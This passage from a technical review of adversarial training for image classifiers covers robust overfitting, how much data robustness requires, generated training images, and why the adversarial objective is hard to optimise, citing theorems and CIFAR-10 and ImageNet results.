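Fitting the training set perfectly need not hurt robustness. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved this for a simplified two-layer transformer. In their model, each picture consists of patches. One patch contains a signal of strength ‖μ‖ that depends on the class, the others contain only random noise, and the attack can change each patch by up to τ. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and τ is smaller than the signal, the network reaches almost zero robust training loss, and its robust test error is at most

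exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

where d is the number of values in a patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and C is a constant. With no attack, the last factor is 1. If the attack can remove half the signal, the factor is 1/4. Taking C to be the same in both cases, a clean error bound of e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, then becomes a robust error bound of e⁻², or 13.5%. For still larger budgets, Zhang and colleagues find that overfitting becomes harmful.

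Every picture in this model has a signal the network can learn. Lee and Chung made the same assumption for a different two-layer network and also proved that its robust test error approaches zero. When they added a small share of pictures whose signal the network could not represent, the robust error rose to about 50%, no better than guessing between the model's two classes. The theorems suggest overfitting is harmless as long as the attack leaves a signal the network can learn in every training picture.

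Neither proof applies directly to CIFAR-10. Both assume that the number of values per patch grows at least as fast as the square of the number of training pictures. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with only 3,072 values each.

### What the remedies recover

Wang and colleagues tested several remedies over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

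| Training method | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, final | WideResNet-34-10, best | WideResNet-34-10, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain min-max loss | 47.51% | 42.31% | 51.94% | 45.87% |
| Weight averaging | 49.89% | 43.83% | 52.65% | 46.34% |
| Weight averaging and CutMix | 49.67% | 49.59% | 55.11% | 53.60% |
| AWP | 50.09% | 49.85% | 53.32% | 53.38% |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% | 54.78% | 54.80% |
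| ReBAT and CutMix | 50.18% | 50.22% | 55.75% | 55.72% |

Early stopping alone recovers 5.2 points for ResNet-18 and 6.1 for the WideResNet. Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights, raises the best result by 2.4 points for ResNet-18 and 0.7 for the WideResNet but doesn't prevent the later decline. Adding CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, nearly removes the decline in ResNet-18 and cuts it to 1.5 points in the WideResNet. ReBAT, Wang and colleagues' own method, keeps the network's outputs close to those of its averaged copy and lowers the learning rate less sharply. With either ReBAT or AWP, the final network is about as good as the best one reached during training. For each network, the best result in the table is 3.6 to 3.8 points above plain training with early stopping.

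Augmentation alone was less effective than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried cutout, which blanks out part of each picture, and mixup, which blends pairs of pictures. Robust error at the end of training was 48.8% with cutout and 49.1% with mixup, compared with 46.9% from early stopping. Ordinary training settings can matter as much as special remedies. Pang and colleagues found that slightly changing the weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, could change robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Weaker decay made the network learn faster and overfit more.

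Adding data gave the largest gain over early stopping alone. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier, the lowest robust error reached during training fell from 46.7% to 40.2%. The error fluctuated widely late in training, so they still needed early stopping to get the full 6.5-point reduction.

### Slow improvement without repeated pictures

A small test suggests that robust overfitting isn't the whole reason adversarial training gains little from extra compute. Wang and colleagues ran longer training with methods meant to prevent it. Going from 200 to 500 epochs raised ResNet-18's final robust accuracy from 49.59% to 49.70% with weight averaging and CutMix, and from 50.22% to 51.32% with ReBAT and CutMix. Longer training became useful again with ReBAT, but the error exponent for that gain is only 0.024, about a sixth of the 0.14 from Jordan's standard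 CIFAR-10 recipes. The comparison is rough, because Jordan's recipes also used larger networks as compute grew.

The single-pass runs of Bartoldson and colleagues are a stronger test because they used each picture only once, so memorising a picture could not lower the loss on it later. The gains from extra compute were still slow, so something other than robust overfitting must limit these runs.

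Repetition can still explain much of why the 320-run grid gained even less from extra compute than the single-pass runs did. Robust overfitting doesn't account for all of that difference, because the network also learns less from a repeated picture than from a new one, even when the repetition does no harm.

Low-quality synthetic images may bring back a problem similar to robust overfitting. Even a network that sees each generated image only once can learn the generator's flaws and become more robust on generated images without improving on real ones. The single-pass results partly support this, since extra images helped less when their quality was poor.

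The two problems would have similar symptoms but different causes, which could be distinguished by testing the network on generated pictures kept out of training. If the network were memorising individual pictures, its robust accuracy on this held-out set would stop improving or fall. If the generated pictures were poor, robust accuracy on the held-out set would keep rising while robust accuracy on real photographs stalled. Early stopping could limit the damage in both cases, but fixing the second problem would require better generated pictures.

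Image quality also seems too small a factor to explain the slow gains. Even with perfect images, the single-pass law predicts that ten times the compute would add only 2.8 points at 10²¹ FLOPs. This prediction is an extrapolation, since no generator is perfect.

The 73.71% run also shows that repetition does little visible harm when most of the data is new. One in eight of the pictures it processed was a CIFAR-10 photograph, so it went through the 50,000 photographs about 1,250 times. That is far more than in the runs where Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting, yet it still finished about a point above the law's prediction.

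## How much more data robust classification needs

Even if a network sees almost every picture only once, so that repetition cannot harm its training, it can still have too few pictures. Several researchers argue that a robust classifier needs many more distinct training pictures than an accurate one. If so, once a network has learned what it can from a fixed dataset, longer adversarial training mostly wastes compute, and only new pictures help.

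### A model in which one example is enough

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave the argument a precise form. They studied a problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, whose inputs consist of d numbers:

x = y · θ + noise

Here θ is a fixed pattern that the learner doesn't know, with entries of typical size 1. The noise is independent in each entry, and its standard deviation σ is a small constant times d^(1/4), so for large d the noise in any single entry is usually much larger than the pattern.

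One labelled example is still enough to train an accurate classifier. The learner uses w = y · x as its estimate of the pattern and classifies a new input by the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. The pattern adds about 1 to each term, or d in total. The noise has random signs and mostly cancels, leaving about σ²√d, a small fraction of d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the classifier's error is at most 1% with high probability.

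An attacker who can change every entry by ε does not depend on chance. Pushing each entry against the sign of w lowers the sum by ε times the combined size of w's entries. With one example, w is mostly noise of size σ, so the attack removes roughly εσd, which is more than the pattern contributes once ε exceeds about 1/σ. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in w to σ/√n. The pattern then outweighs the attack if n is at least about ε²σ², so the number of examples needed grows as

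n ∝ ε² · √d

Suppose inputs have 3,072 values, as CIFAR-10 pictures do, and the noise level gives a classifier trained on one example a clean error of 1%. Under attacks of size ε = 1/4, a quarter of the pattern's size, the same classifier gets about 49% of inputs wrong. By this calculation, training on about five examples lowers the robust error to 1%. This gap in the data required is modest, but it widens as the inputs get larger.

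Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every method has a robust error close to 50%, the same as always giving one answer. After n examples, the learner has a best estimate z of the pattern. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs from the two classes scatter around z and −z with the same spread. If no entry of z is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then scatter around zero, and the learner can't tell them apart. With few examples, z always stays small enough for the attacker to do this.

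The gap depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every entry is +1 or −1, with some flipped at random. Rounding each entry to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is again enough for robust classification. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images a network needed to become robust on it. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

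### A tiny feature that reveals the label

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, showed that the gap can be much larger. They proved that for any number of training examples, there is a family of two-class problems on which every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists for each problem and an accurate one is easy to learn.

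Each input has d − 1 large features, which are +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny feature of size δ. An arbitrary rule φ assigns a label to every combination of the large features, as if by coin flip. The tiny feature equals δ times the label, so a standard classifier can predict the label from that feature's sign alone.

An attacker can erase the tiny feature with a change of size δ. A classifier that knew the whole table would be unaffected, because small changes do not flip the large features. But the table's entries are unrelated, so learning one does not help predict the rest, and a robust learner can only memorise them. With n = 50,000, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these, and the learner has to guess on the others, so its robust error is at least 49.4%. Each additional large feature doubles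 the size of the table, so the number of examples needed grows exponentially with d.

Similar pictures usually share a label, which makes them unlike this table. Prach and Lampert also proved that exponentially many examples are enough whenever a robust classifier exists and the inputs are bounded, because a classifier can copy the label of the nearest training example. For CIFAR-10 and a margin of 8/255, the number of examples given by their formula has more than 4,600 digits. The two theorems describe the worst case, and only experiments can show how closely real pictures resemble it.

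### More pictures or more compute

Most of Prach and Lampert's experiments used 1-Lipschitz networks rather than adversarially trained ones. The outputs of a 1-Lipschitz network change no more than its inputs do, measured by Euclidean distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes it possible to prove robustness with a single forward pass. If the highest class score exceeds the second highest by more than √2 · ε, no input change of Euclidean length ε can alter the prediction. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with such a margin, which is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

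Prach and Lampert allowed changes with a total length of 36/255. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of that length shifts each colour value by about 0.65 on the 0 to 255 scale, far less than the usual limit of 8. But an attacker can concentrate the change on a few values.

One experiment separated the effect of data from that of compute by training on subsets of CIFAR-10 and increasing the number of epochs to match. Half the images got twice the epochs, so total compute stayed the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy. Training for longer on a fixed dataset raised accuracy much less, and the gains levelled off. This is the clearest evidence that extra compute is wasted when distinct images are scarce, although it comes from a different kind of robust training.

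The same pattern appeared on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Certified accuracy starts near chance, rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images, and levels off as it nears 100%. On CIFAR-10, the rise continued when Prach and Lampert trained on up to a million generated images, but eventually slowed because they did not enlarge the networks.

They suggest two reasons for the logarithm. The first is that a prediction may depend on only a few nearby training pictures. The nth picture then has a chance of about 1/n of being one of them, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows as the logarithm of n. The second is that the distance to the nearest training picture shrinks as n^(−1/d\*), where d\* is the effective number of dimensions in which pictures vary. They estimate d\* at about 28 for CIFAR-10, and with so many dimensions the distance falls almost linearly with log n. At that rate,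 bringing the nearest picture within a distance of about 1 would take some 10³¹ pictures, so copying the nearest picture's label is not a practical way to achieve robustness.

Extra data seems to have helped less in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, where most models had no adversarial training. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2-point fall in attack success, compared with a gain of about 17 points in certified accuracy at Prach and Lampert's rate. The comparison is loose because the attacks used masks, corruptions and style changes of unlimited size. Better selection could also make up for quantity, since a model trained on a curated dataset was slightly more robust than models trained on about 155 times as many images.

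### What a robust classifier cannot use

Prach and Lampert also looked in real pictures for a counterpart to the tiny feature. They used principal components, which are directions in the space of pictures, ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. They removed some of the 3,072 directions from CIFAR-10 and trained both kinds of network on what remained.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, standard network | Certified robust accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
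| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The 2,560 directions with the least variance hold only 2% of the total, yet a standard network trained on them classifies 85% of test pictures correctly. With only the last 1,024 directions, which hold 0.02% of the variance, accuracy is still 39%. A robust classifier cannot rely on such faint signals, because a small change can erase them. The last row of the table, which matches the theorem most closely, keeps the largest directions, which are robust but carry little information about the class, and the smallest, which are informative but fragile. Without the middle directions, a standard network loses 8 points of accuracy and a robust one loses 27.

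In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exist because networks learn features that are useful on new pictures but easy to alter. Their definition of a feature covers any function of the picture. Prach and Lampert consider this definition too general to reveal much about a dataset, and their experiment shows that even some simple linear directions are useful but easy to alter.

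But losing the smallest directions can't explain most of the gap between clean and robust accuracy. A standard network trained on only the largest 512 directions still reaches 91%, while the robust one reaches 61%. Most of the difficulty must therefore come from the larger directions, perhaps from fragile patterns that combine many of them. The network design doesn't explain the gap either. Prach and Lampert trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture to 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy by changing only the loss.

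### Pictures without labels

Collecting labelled pictures takes a lot of work, but robustness may not require more labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the extra examples needed for robustness can all be unlabelled. A first classifier, trained on enough labelled examples to be fairly accurate, assigns labels to many unlabelled ones, and the learner then averages those examples as before. Some of the assigned labels are wrong, but at least a sixth of the pattern remains after averaging, while the noise cancels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) came to a similar conclusion for a mixture of Gaussians.

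To test this on CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. They labelled these images with a standard classifier, then used TRADES to train on them together with the original 50,000. Robust accuracy under their strongest attack rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. With 100,000 extra images the gain was about half as large, though they warn that tuning difficulties make the trend hard to judge. Two strong forms of data augmentation gave essentially no improvement.

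Their experiment on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, tested how much extra pictures help with guessed labels and with true ones. Training on 73,000 pictures gave a robust accuracy of 75.3% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Adding 531,000 pictures with guessed labels raised it to 86.0%, and using the true labels for those pictures raised it to 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) likewise found that unlabelled pictures gave more than 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

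### Generated pictures

By 2021 researchers were replacing collected images with generated ones. Gowal and colleagues used a million generated images in the recipe that the 320-run study later tried to reproduce. In 2023 Wang, Pang and colleagues used up to 50 million from a better diffusion model. The next table shows progress on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues collected most of these results, and the last row is the 73.71% network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

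| Distinct generated pictures | Network | Pictures shown in training | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 10 million | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 120 million | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 70.69% |
| 300 million | WideResNet-94-16 | 500 million | 73.71% |

The first million images came with a gain of 8 points, even though the network was smaller. Later gains needed far more images and also came with larger networks or longer training, so the table doesn't reveal how much of those gains came from data alone.

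Generated images also help at higher resolutions. In 2026, Huang and colleagues added 4 million of them to adversarial training on ImageNet, starting from networks already pretrained at large scale. Robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 rose from 49.40% to 54.34% for a ConvNeXt and from 51.62% to 54.88% for a vision transformer. For 1-Lipschitz networks, Brau and colleagues report gains in certified accuracy of up to 8 points, but doubt that the gains will keep growing indefinitely.

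Wang, Pang and colleagues trained their generator only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs, so a classifier trained on its output is still learning from those photographs. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every learning method, so in their model generated pictures could not reduce the data required below that bound. On CIFAR-10, however, generated pictures raised robust accuracy from 55% to more than 70%. The photographs therefore contained enough information for at least that much robustness, and ordinary adversarial training did not extract it. Data still limits the training procedure, but 50,000 photographs are a weaker limit in principle than the early results suggested.

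Huang and colleagues' method of matching a classifier's internal activations to those of the diffusion model fits this account. It raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 points when training used no generated images, but by only 0.6 to 1.3 points when it did. Activation matching and generated images may partly supply the same missing information.

### How poor pictures limit the gain

Irrelevant pictures make unlabelled data less useful. Carmon and colleagues analysed a version of the Gaussian model in which only a fraction α of the unlabelled examples contain the pattern and the rest are pure noise. The number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of 1/α, so the total grows by a factor of 1/α². If half the examples are irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many in total to become as robust as before. In their CIFAR-10 tests, extra pictures still gave a noticeable gain when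 only half were relevant.

Systematic flaws are worse, because more pictures from the same generator repeat them. In the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, a higher FID raises the floor. Poor pictures also mean that more of any extra compute should go into a larger network. When the team fitted the best runs at each compute budget C directly, the best number of pictures grew only as C^0.27 with their worst generator, compared with C^0.43 with one of the better ones.

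How easy the added pictures are to classify may matter as well as their realism. Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that diffusion models produce pictures that are easier to classify than real ones. They found that networks trained on such pictures needed fewer internal dimensions to classify CIFAR-10. The extra pictures in SVHN are also easier than the core set, and they still added more than 10 points of robust accuracy.

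### A larger constant or a smaller exponent

If robust classifiers needed a fixed multiple of the pictures, their curve would shift but keep the same exponent, just as it would if each step took nine times the compute. The gap in the Gaussian model is roughly of this kind, because the factor of ε²√d depends on the size of the attack and the number of values in a picture, not on how much data the learner already has. The gap therefore doesn't explain why robust accuracy would improve more slowly with each further tenfold increase in compute.

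Prach and Lampert's construction leads to neither a larger constant nor a smaller exponent. A learner that memorises a table with M entries has a robust error of about

½ · e^(−n/M)

With 4.2 million entries, the error is 49.4% after 50,000 examples, 44.4% after 500,000 and 15% after 5 million. Most of the improvement comes after 500,000 examples, whereas the gains on CIFAR-10 are steady.

The measured exponents are lower for robust classifiers than they would be if robust classification only needed a fixed multiple of the data. Bartoldson and colleagues found an exponent of 0.23 for data, which means that doubling the data removes 15% of the reducible error. For standard classifiers on CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues found an exponent of 0.66, which means that doubling removes 37%. Those studies used very different amounts of data, but Prach and Lampert's subsets are closer in size to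 Rosenfeld and colleagues'. Prach and Lampert's last doubling raised certified accuracy by 5 points to 62%, cutting the certified error from about 43% to 38%, an exponent of 0.18. That error includes any that more data could not remove, so the exponent for the removable part may be higher.

Comparisons within a single study give less support for a smaller exponent. In Carmon and colleagues' SVHN experiment, about eight times the data cut both errors of the adversarially trained networks by a little over 40%, the robust error from 24.7% to 14.0% and the clean error from 5.3% to 2.9%. On CIFAR-10, the 500,000 extra pictures cut the robust error by 16% and a standard classifier's clean error by 10%, from about 4.0% to 3.6%. The guessed labels probably limited the standard classifier's improvement, since they came from a network with about the same clean error.

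*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) even reports a case where adversarial training benefits more from extra data than standard training does. The attack covers a 2-by-2 patch of a CIFAR-10 image with a black mask. Adversarial training had a higher robust error than standard training with few training images and a lower one with many, so its error fell faster over that range.

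They explain the effect with a linear classifier whose classes lie a distance r apart along one informative direction. Training against shifts of size ε along that direction multiplies its weight, relative to the uninformative directions, by (r − 2ε)/r, which is a quarter when r = 12 and ε = 4.5. With few training examples, the classifier then relies too heavily on accidental differences between them. The result applies to attacks aimed at the informative part of a picture, but not necessarily to the usual ℓ∞ attacks.

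The need for more data therefore explains why extra compute helps so little on a fixed dataset, but it is a weaker explanation for slow gains when the dataset grows too. Robust error could still fall with a smaller exponent if the features that survive an attack are harder to learn from, and not just available in fewer examples. One could test this by using standard training on images without the fragile features, at several dataset sizes. If clean error fell as slowly as robust error does, the remaining features would explain the low exponent. If it fell at the usual rate for standard training, the cause would more likely be the training procedure or the network.

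## Why the adversarial objective is harder to optimise

Even with enough images and a suitable network, adversarial training could fall short because its objective is hard to optimise with gradient descent. Each weight update can change which alteration of an image raises the loss most, so the network trains on images that keep changing, whereas in standard training they stay the same. This makes the loss less smooth and slows convergence, but there is little evidence that it explains why robust accuracy gains so little from extra compute.

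### How the worst alteration makes gradients jump

A training step computes the gradient at the current weights and relies on the gradient being similar a short distance away. This assumption fails when two very different alterations of an image increase the loss by almost the same amount. A tiny change in the weights can then make the attack switch from one alteration to the other, which abruptly changes the gradient.

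*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu et al., 2020) uses a classifier with a single weight θ and a single input, x = 1, to show how an attack can make the slope of the loss jump. The loss is log(1 + e^(θx)), so training should push θ below zero. An attacker can change x by up to ε. The worst input is 1 + ε if θ is positive and 1 − ε if θ is negative. The slope at θ = 0 is half the input, so it jumps from (1 − ε)/2 on the left to (1 + ε)/2 on the right.

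With ε = 0.6, the two slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. Both are positive, so gradient descent still moves θ in the right direction. With ε = 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, and the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the classifier gives every input the same answer. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens for linear classifiers in general once ε is large enough.

For neural networks, they prove a bound on how much the gradient of the adversarial loss can differ between two sets of weights:

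‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ ≤ a · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε · b

The constant a limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and b limits how fast it changes with the picture. The first term shrinks to zero as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second does not, because the two worst pictures can lie on opposite sides of the original, up to 2ε apart. Liu and colleagues call the resulting jumps "gradient scattering".

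The usual proof that stochastic gradient descent reaches a critical point, where the gradient is zero, needs the second term to vanish. With an attack, Liu and colleagues can only show that large gradients become rare. For example, in a long enough run with a suitable constant step size, the chance that the gradient exceeds 10 · ε · b is below 5%. Losing the usual guarantee does not prove that training fails, because the bound describes the largest possible jump, not a typical one.

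Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several perturbation budgets. In the first 2,000 updates, networks with a large budget had small gradients and stayed close to their starting weights. In the last 2,000, the gradient was almost zero in standard training, but in adversarial training it was larger for larger budgets, so the weights of those networks still had not settled.

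Another experiment compared the attacks found after moving a trained network's weights a short way in opposite directions. The attacks barely changed along a random direction. Along the direction in which the loss curves most, they became much less alike and robust error rose sharply. The large changes in the attacks therefore seem to be concentrated in a few directions of high curvature.

### Raising the budget gradually

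Liu and colleagues address this by starting training with ε = 0 and raising it to the full budget over the first part of the run, which takes no extra compute. The next table compares a constant budget with one that rises linearly. Robust error is the error under the PGD attack used in training, with a budget of 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network and dataset | Clean error, constant ε | Clean error, rising ε | Robust error, constant ε | Robust error, rising ε |
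| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.56% | 1.06% | 8.58% | 6.69% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 28.25% | 23.56% | 56.22% | 56.09% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 18.62% | 18.55% | 55.00% | 53.46% |

On MNIST, gradually raising ε also made training work with a wider range of learning rates. Gradually raising the learning rate instead did not have a similar benefit.

The gains in robustness on CIFAR-10 are small. VGG gained almost nothing and ResNet-18 gained 1.5 points, while early stopping improved a ResNet-18 by about 5 points in the experiments on robust overfitting. Part of the 1.5 points may come from milder overfitting, because the table reports networks after 200 epochs. When Liu and colleagues restarted the learning rate twice and combined three saved networks, the robust error of ResNet-18 fell to 48.98% with a constant budget and 48.60% with a rising one. Nearly all of that improvement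 came from the restarts and the combination.

### Does the attack make the loss sharper?

The sharpness of a loss is its largest curvature in any direction of the weights. It matters for optimisation because gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds 2/η. A sharper loss therefore requires smaller steps, and usually more of them. (The section on robust overfitting covers sharpness as a possible cause of poor generalisation.)

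Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, explain how an attack can add curvature. They study a linear classifier with weights w and two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The attacker can change the input by a total Euclidean length of ε. The worst change points directly against the correct answer, which turns the loss into

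log(1 + exp(−y · w·x + ε‖w‖))

The attack adds only the term ε‖w‖. This term grows at a constant rate as w gets longer, so it has no curvature in the direction of w. In every perpendicular direction, its curvature is ε/‖w‖. Yamada and colleagues find that the whole loss has half this curvature at its minimum, ε/(2‖w‖). If the weights keep the same length, sharpness is therefore proportional to ε.

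The theorem covers an extreme case, in which the gradient is zero for every training example separately. This is possible only if the alteration is as large as the input and can erase it, leaving the classifier to guess. The basic idea still holds without that assumption, since ε‖w‖ adds some curvature at any weights. In tests on handwritten zeros and ones, the three largest curvatures rose almost in proportion to ε, while random noise of the same size hardly affected the loss surface. The loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also became sharper as ε grew, and Liu and colleagues found the same.

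In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (November 2026), Feng and Paudice reported a different pattern within single training runs. They trained four kinds of small network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using the whole set for every update and a constant step size, η. In standard training, sharpness usually rose to about 2/η and then oscillated around that value, a behaviour known as the edge of stability. In adversarial training, it also rose at first but then drifted down to well below 2/η. Randomly changing the loss at each step did not cause this decline, so the cause is not simply that the pictures keep changing.

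The results do not directly contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues compared networks trained with different budgets, whereas Feng and Paudice followed sharpness over time, with budgets of only 2/255 to 4/255 and a squared loss. They computed the curvature with the altered pictures held fixed, which leaves out the jumps when the worst alteration changes, so low measured curvature does not mean that the adversarial loss is smooth. But the downward drift in sharpness makes it harder to attribute slow training to sharpness alone.

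### How fast the adversarial loss can fall

Feng and Paudice also studied a case where the loss can stay high only because of optimisation. They assumed that some linear classifier labels every training example correctly under every allowed alteration, so the adversarial logistic loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. On any one such dataset, gradient descent with a constant step size reduces the loss roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

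With small steps, standard training reduces the loss at about the same rate as adversarial training, roughly 1/T after T steps. Earlier work showed that standard training can reach about 1/T² with a large step size matched to the length of the run. Halving the loss takes twice as many steps at the first rate but only about 1.4 times as many at the second. If adversarial training could never reach the faster rate, it would have a lower exponent than standard training.

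Feng and Paudice prove that no constant step size guarantees the faster rate, or any other rate that holds for all datasets. For each run length T, they construct a one-example dataset. One of the example's values is 2, and the other 16T⁴ are so small that the attack can reverse them. The ideal classifier ignores the small values, but gradient descent keeps overshooting zero on their weights. With small steps, the weight on the large value grows too slowly, and with large steps, the combined penalty from the small values outweighs the progress. After T steps, the loss is still above a constant that depends only on the attack budget. If the run continues forever, the loss approaches zero but still rises from time to time.

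The theorem's example is a worst case, far from real pictures. For a run of 100 steps, it needs inputs with 1.6 billion values each, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. With an attack budget of 1, the guaranteed constant is only 0.005, compared with a loss of 0.69 at the start. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it is weak evidence about how quickly the loss falls on an ordinary dataset.

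### An exact model with a floor

If the adversarial loss cannot reach zero, its curve can flatten even when optimisation works well. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses a model in which this cause of flattening can be separated from poor optimisation. The learner predicts a number from d Gaussian inputs, and the correct answer is a fixed linear function of them. Stochastic gradient descent uses each example once. The attacker can shift the input by a distance of up to δ, and the analysis calculates the worst shift exactly instead of searching for it. As d grows, the random training curve approaches a smooth one that can be calculated in advance.

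For a predictor with weights X, the adversarial risk (the expected loss under attack) is

R(X) + δ · √(2/π) · ‖X‖ · √(2R(X)) + (δ²/2) · ‖X‖²

where R(X) is the ordinary risk, half the mean squared error. The other two terms penalise large weights, which make the prediction more sensitive to a shift.

Sabelli then assumes a power-law spectrum, so that some directions of the input vary much more than others. The variance in direction j is (j/d)^α, and the squared weight of the correct function in that direction is 1/d times the variance to the power −β. If αβ < 1 and the constant learning rate is small enough, the adversarial risk stays between two positive constants as d grows, however long training continues. The lower constant is

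δ² / (2(1 + δ²)) · 1 / (1 + α(1 − β))

No linear predictor can get below this floor, whatever the training method, so it is not a failure of gradient descent. The middle term of the adversarial risk is never negative, so dropping it cannot raise the risk. The remaining terms form the ridge regression objective, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. The minimum of this objective over all possible weights is at least the lower constant, so the adversarial risk must also be at least that constant.

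The floor can be substantial. The lower constant is δ²/(1 + δ²) times the risk of always predicting zero, or one fifth of that risk for δ = 0.5. If every direction varies equally (α = 0), always predicting zero gives an adversarial risk of 0.5 at this δ, the best possible predictor gives 0.125, and the lower constant is 0.1.

With δ = 0, the model is standard least squares and the risk has no floor. If the weights start at zero, Sabelli's equations then imply that the risk eventually falls roughly as t^−(1 − β + 1/α), where t is proportional to the number of examples. With α = 1 and β = 0, ten times as many examples cut the risk by a factor of about 100. But under attack the total risk levels off, so a power law fitted without a floor would give a far lower exponent.

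In this model, the attack does not seem to make the minimum harder to approach. In standard least squares, progress is slowest along directions with little variance, where the loss is almost flat. Sabelli shows that any δ above zero gives the adversarial risk at least a fixed amount of curvature in every direction. Apart from constant factors, the training curve resembles that of standard least squares with a changing learning rate and ridge penalty.

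With a constant learning rate, least squares under attack lacks the guarantee of steady progress all the way to the minimum that standard least squares can have when the targets contain no noise. This is because the loss at the minimum is still positive under attack, and each new example keeps changing the weights. According to Sabelli's formula, standard training on noisy targets has the same problem. Lowering the learning rate as training approaches the minimum avoids it in both cases.

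The linear model shows that a flat curve of total loss is weak evidence of difficult optimisation, though it can't show how a deep network behaves under attack. The floor in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law, which is about three quarters of the loss at 10²¹ FLOPs, could have a similar origin.

### Longer attacks and single-step collapse

Sabelli's learner uses the exact worst alteration, whereas PGD only searches for it. If the search is weak, the network trains on pictures that are too easy. Longer attacks can help, but they gain little for the compute they use. With the plain min-max loss, the third attack step that Singh and colleagues tried on ImageNet raises the compute per update by 29%. Its small gains in robust accuracy give an error exponent of roughly 0.05 for the smallest network and 0.01 for the largest, compared with about 0.11 for using a larger network.

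Longer attacks can therefore flatten a compute curve even when the optimiser works properly. In the 320-run grid, compute varies by a factor of about 160. Attack length accounts for a factor of 5.5, or one third of that range on a logarithmic scale. If the longer attacks added no robustness, excluding their extra compute would raise the fitted accuracy exponent only from 0.01 to about 0.015. The low return on attack steps therefore explains some of the flatness of that study's curve, but not most of it. It explains none of the slow gains in the runs of Bartoldson and colleagues, who always used ten steps.

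Shortening the attack to a single step saves a lot of compute but can make training collapse. *SORA* (2026) describes how, within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD typically drops to 0% while accuracy under the single-step attack rises quickly. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The network has learned to handle the one alteration that the training attack produces, but a longer search finds others that still fool it. The training loss doesn't reveal this failure because it measures only the single-step attack.

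This differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually, but the two may have something in common. Wei and colleagues found that features shared between classes fade during robust overfitting and almost disappear when single-step training collapses.

The cause is still under study. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network has learned to react to. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the weights.

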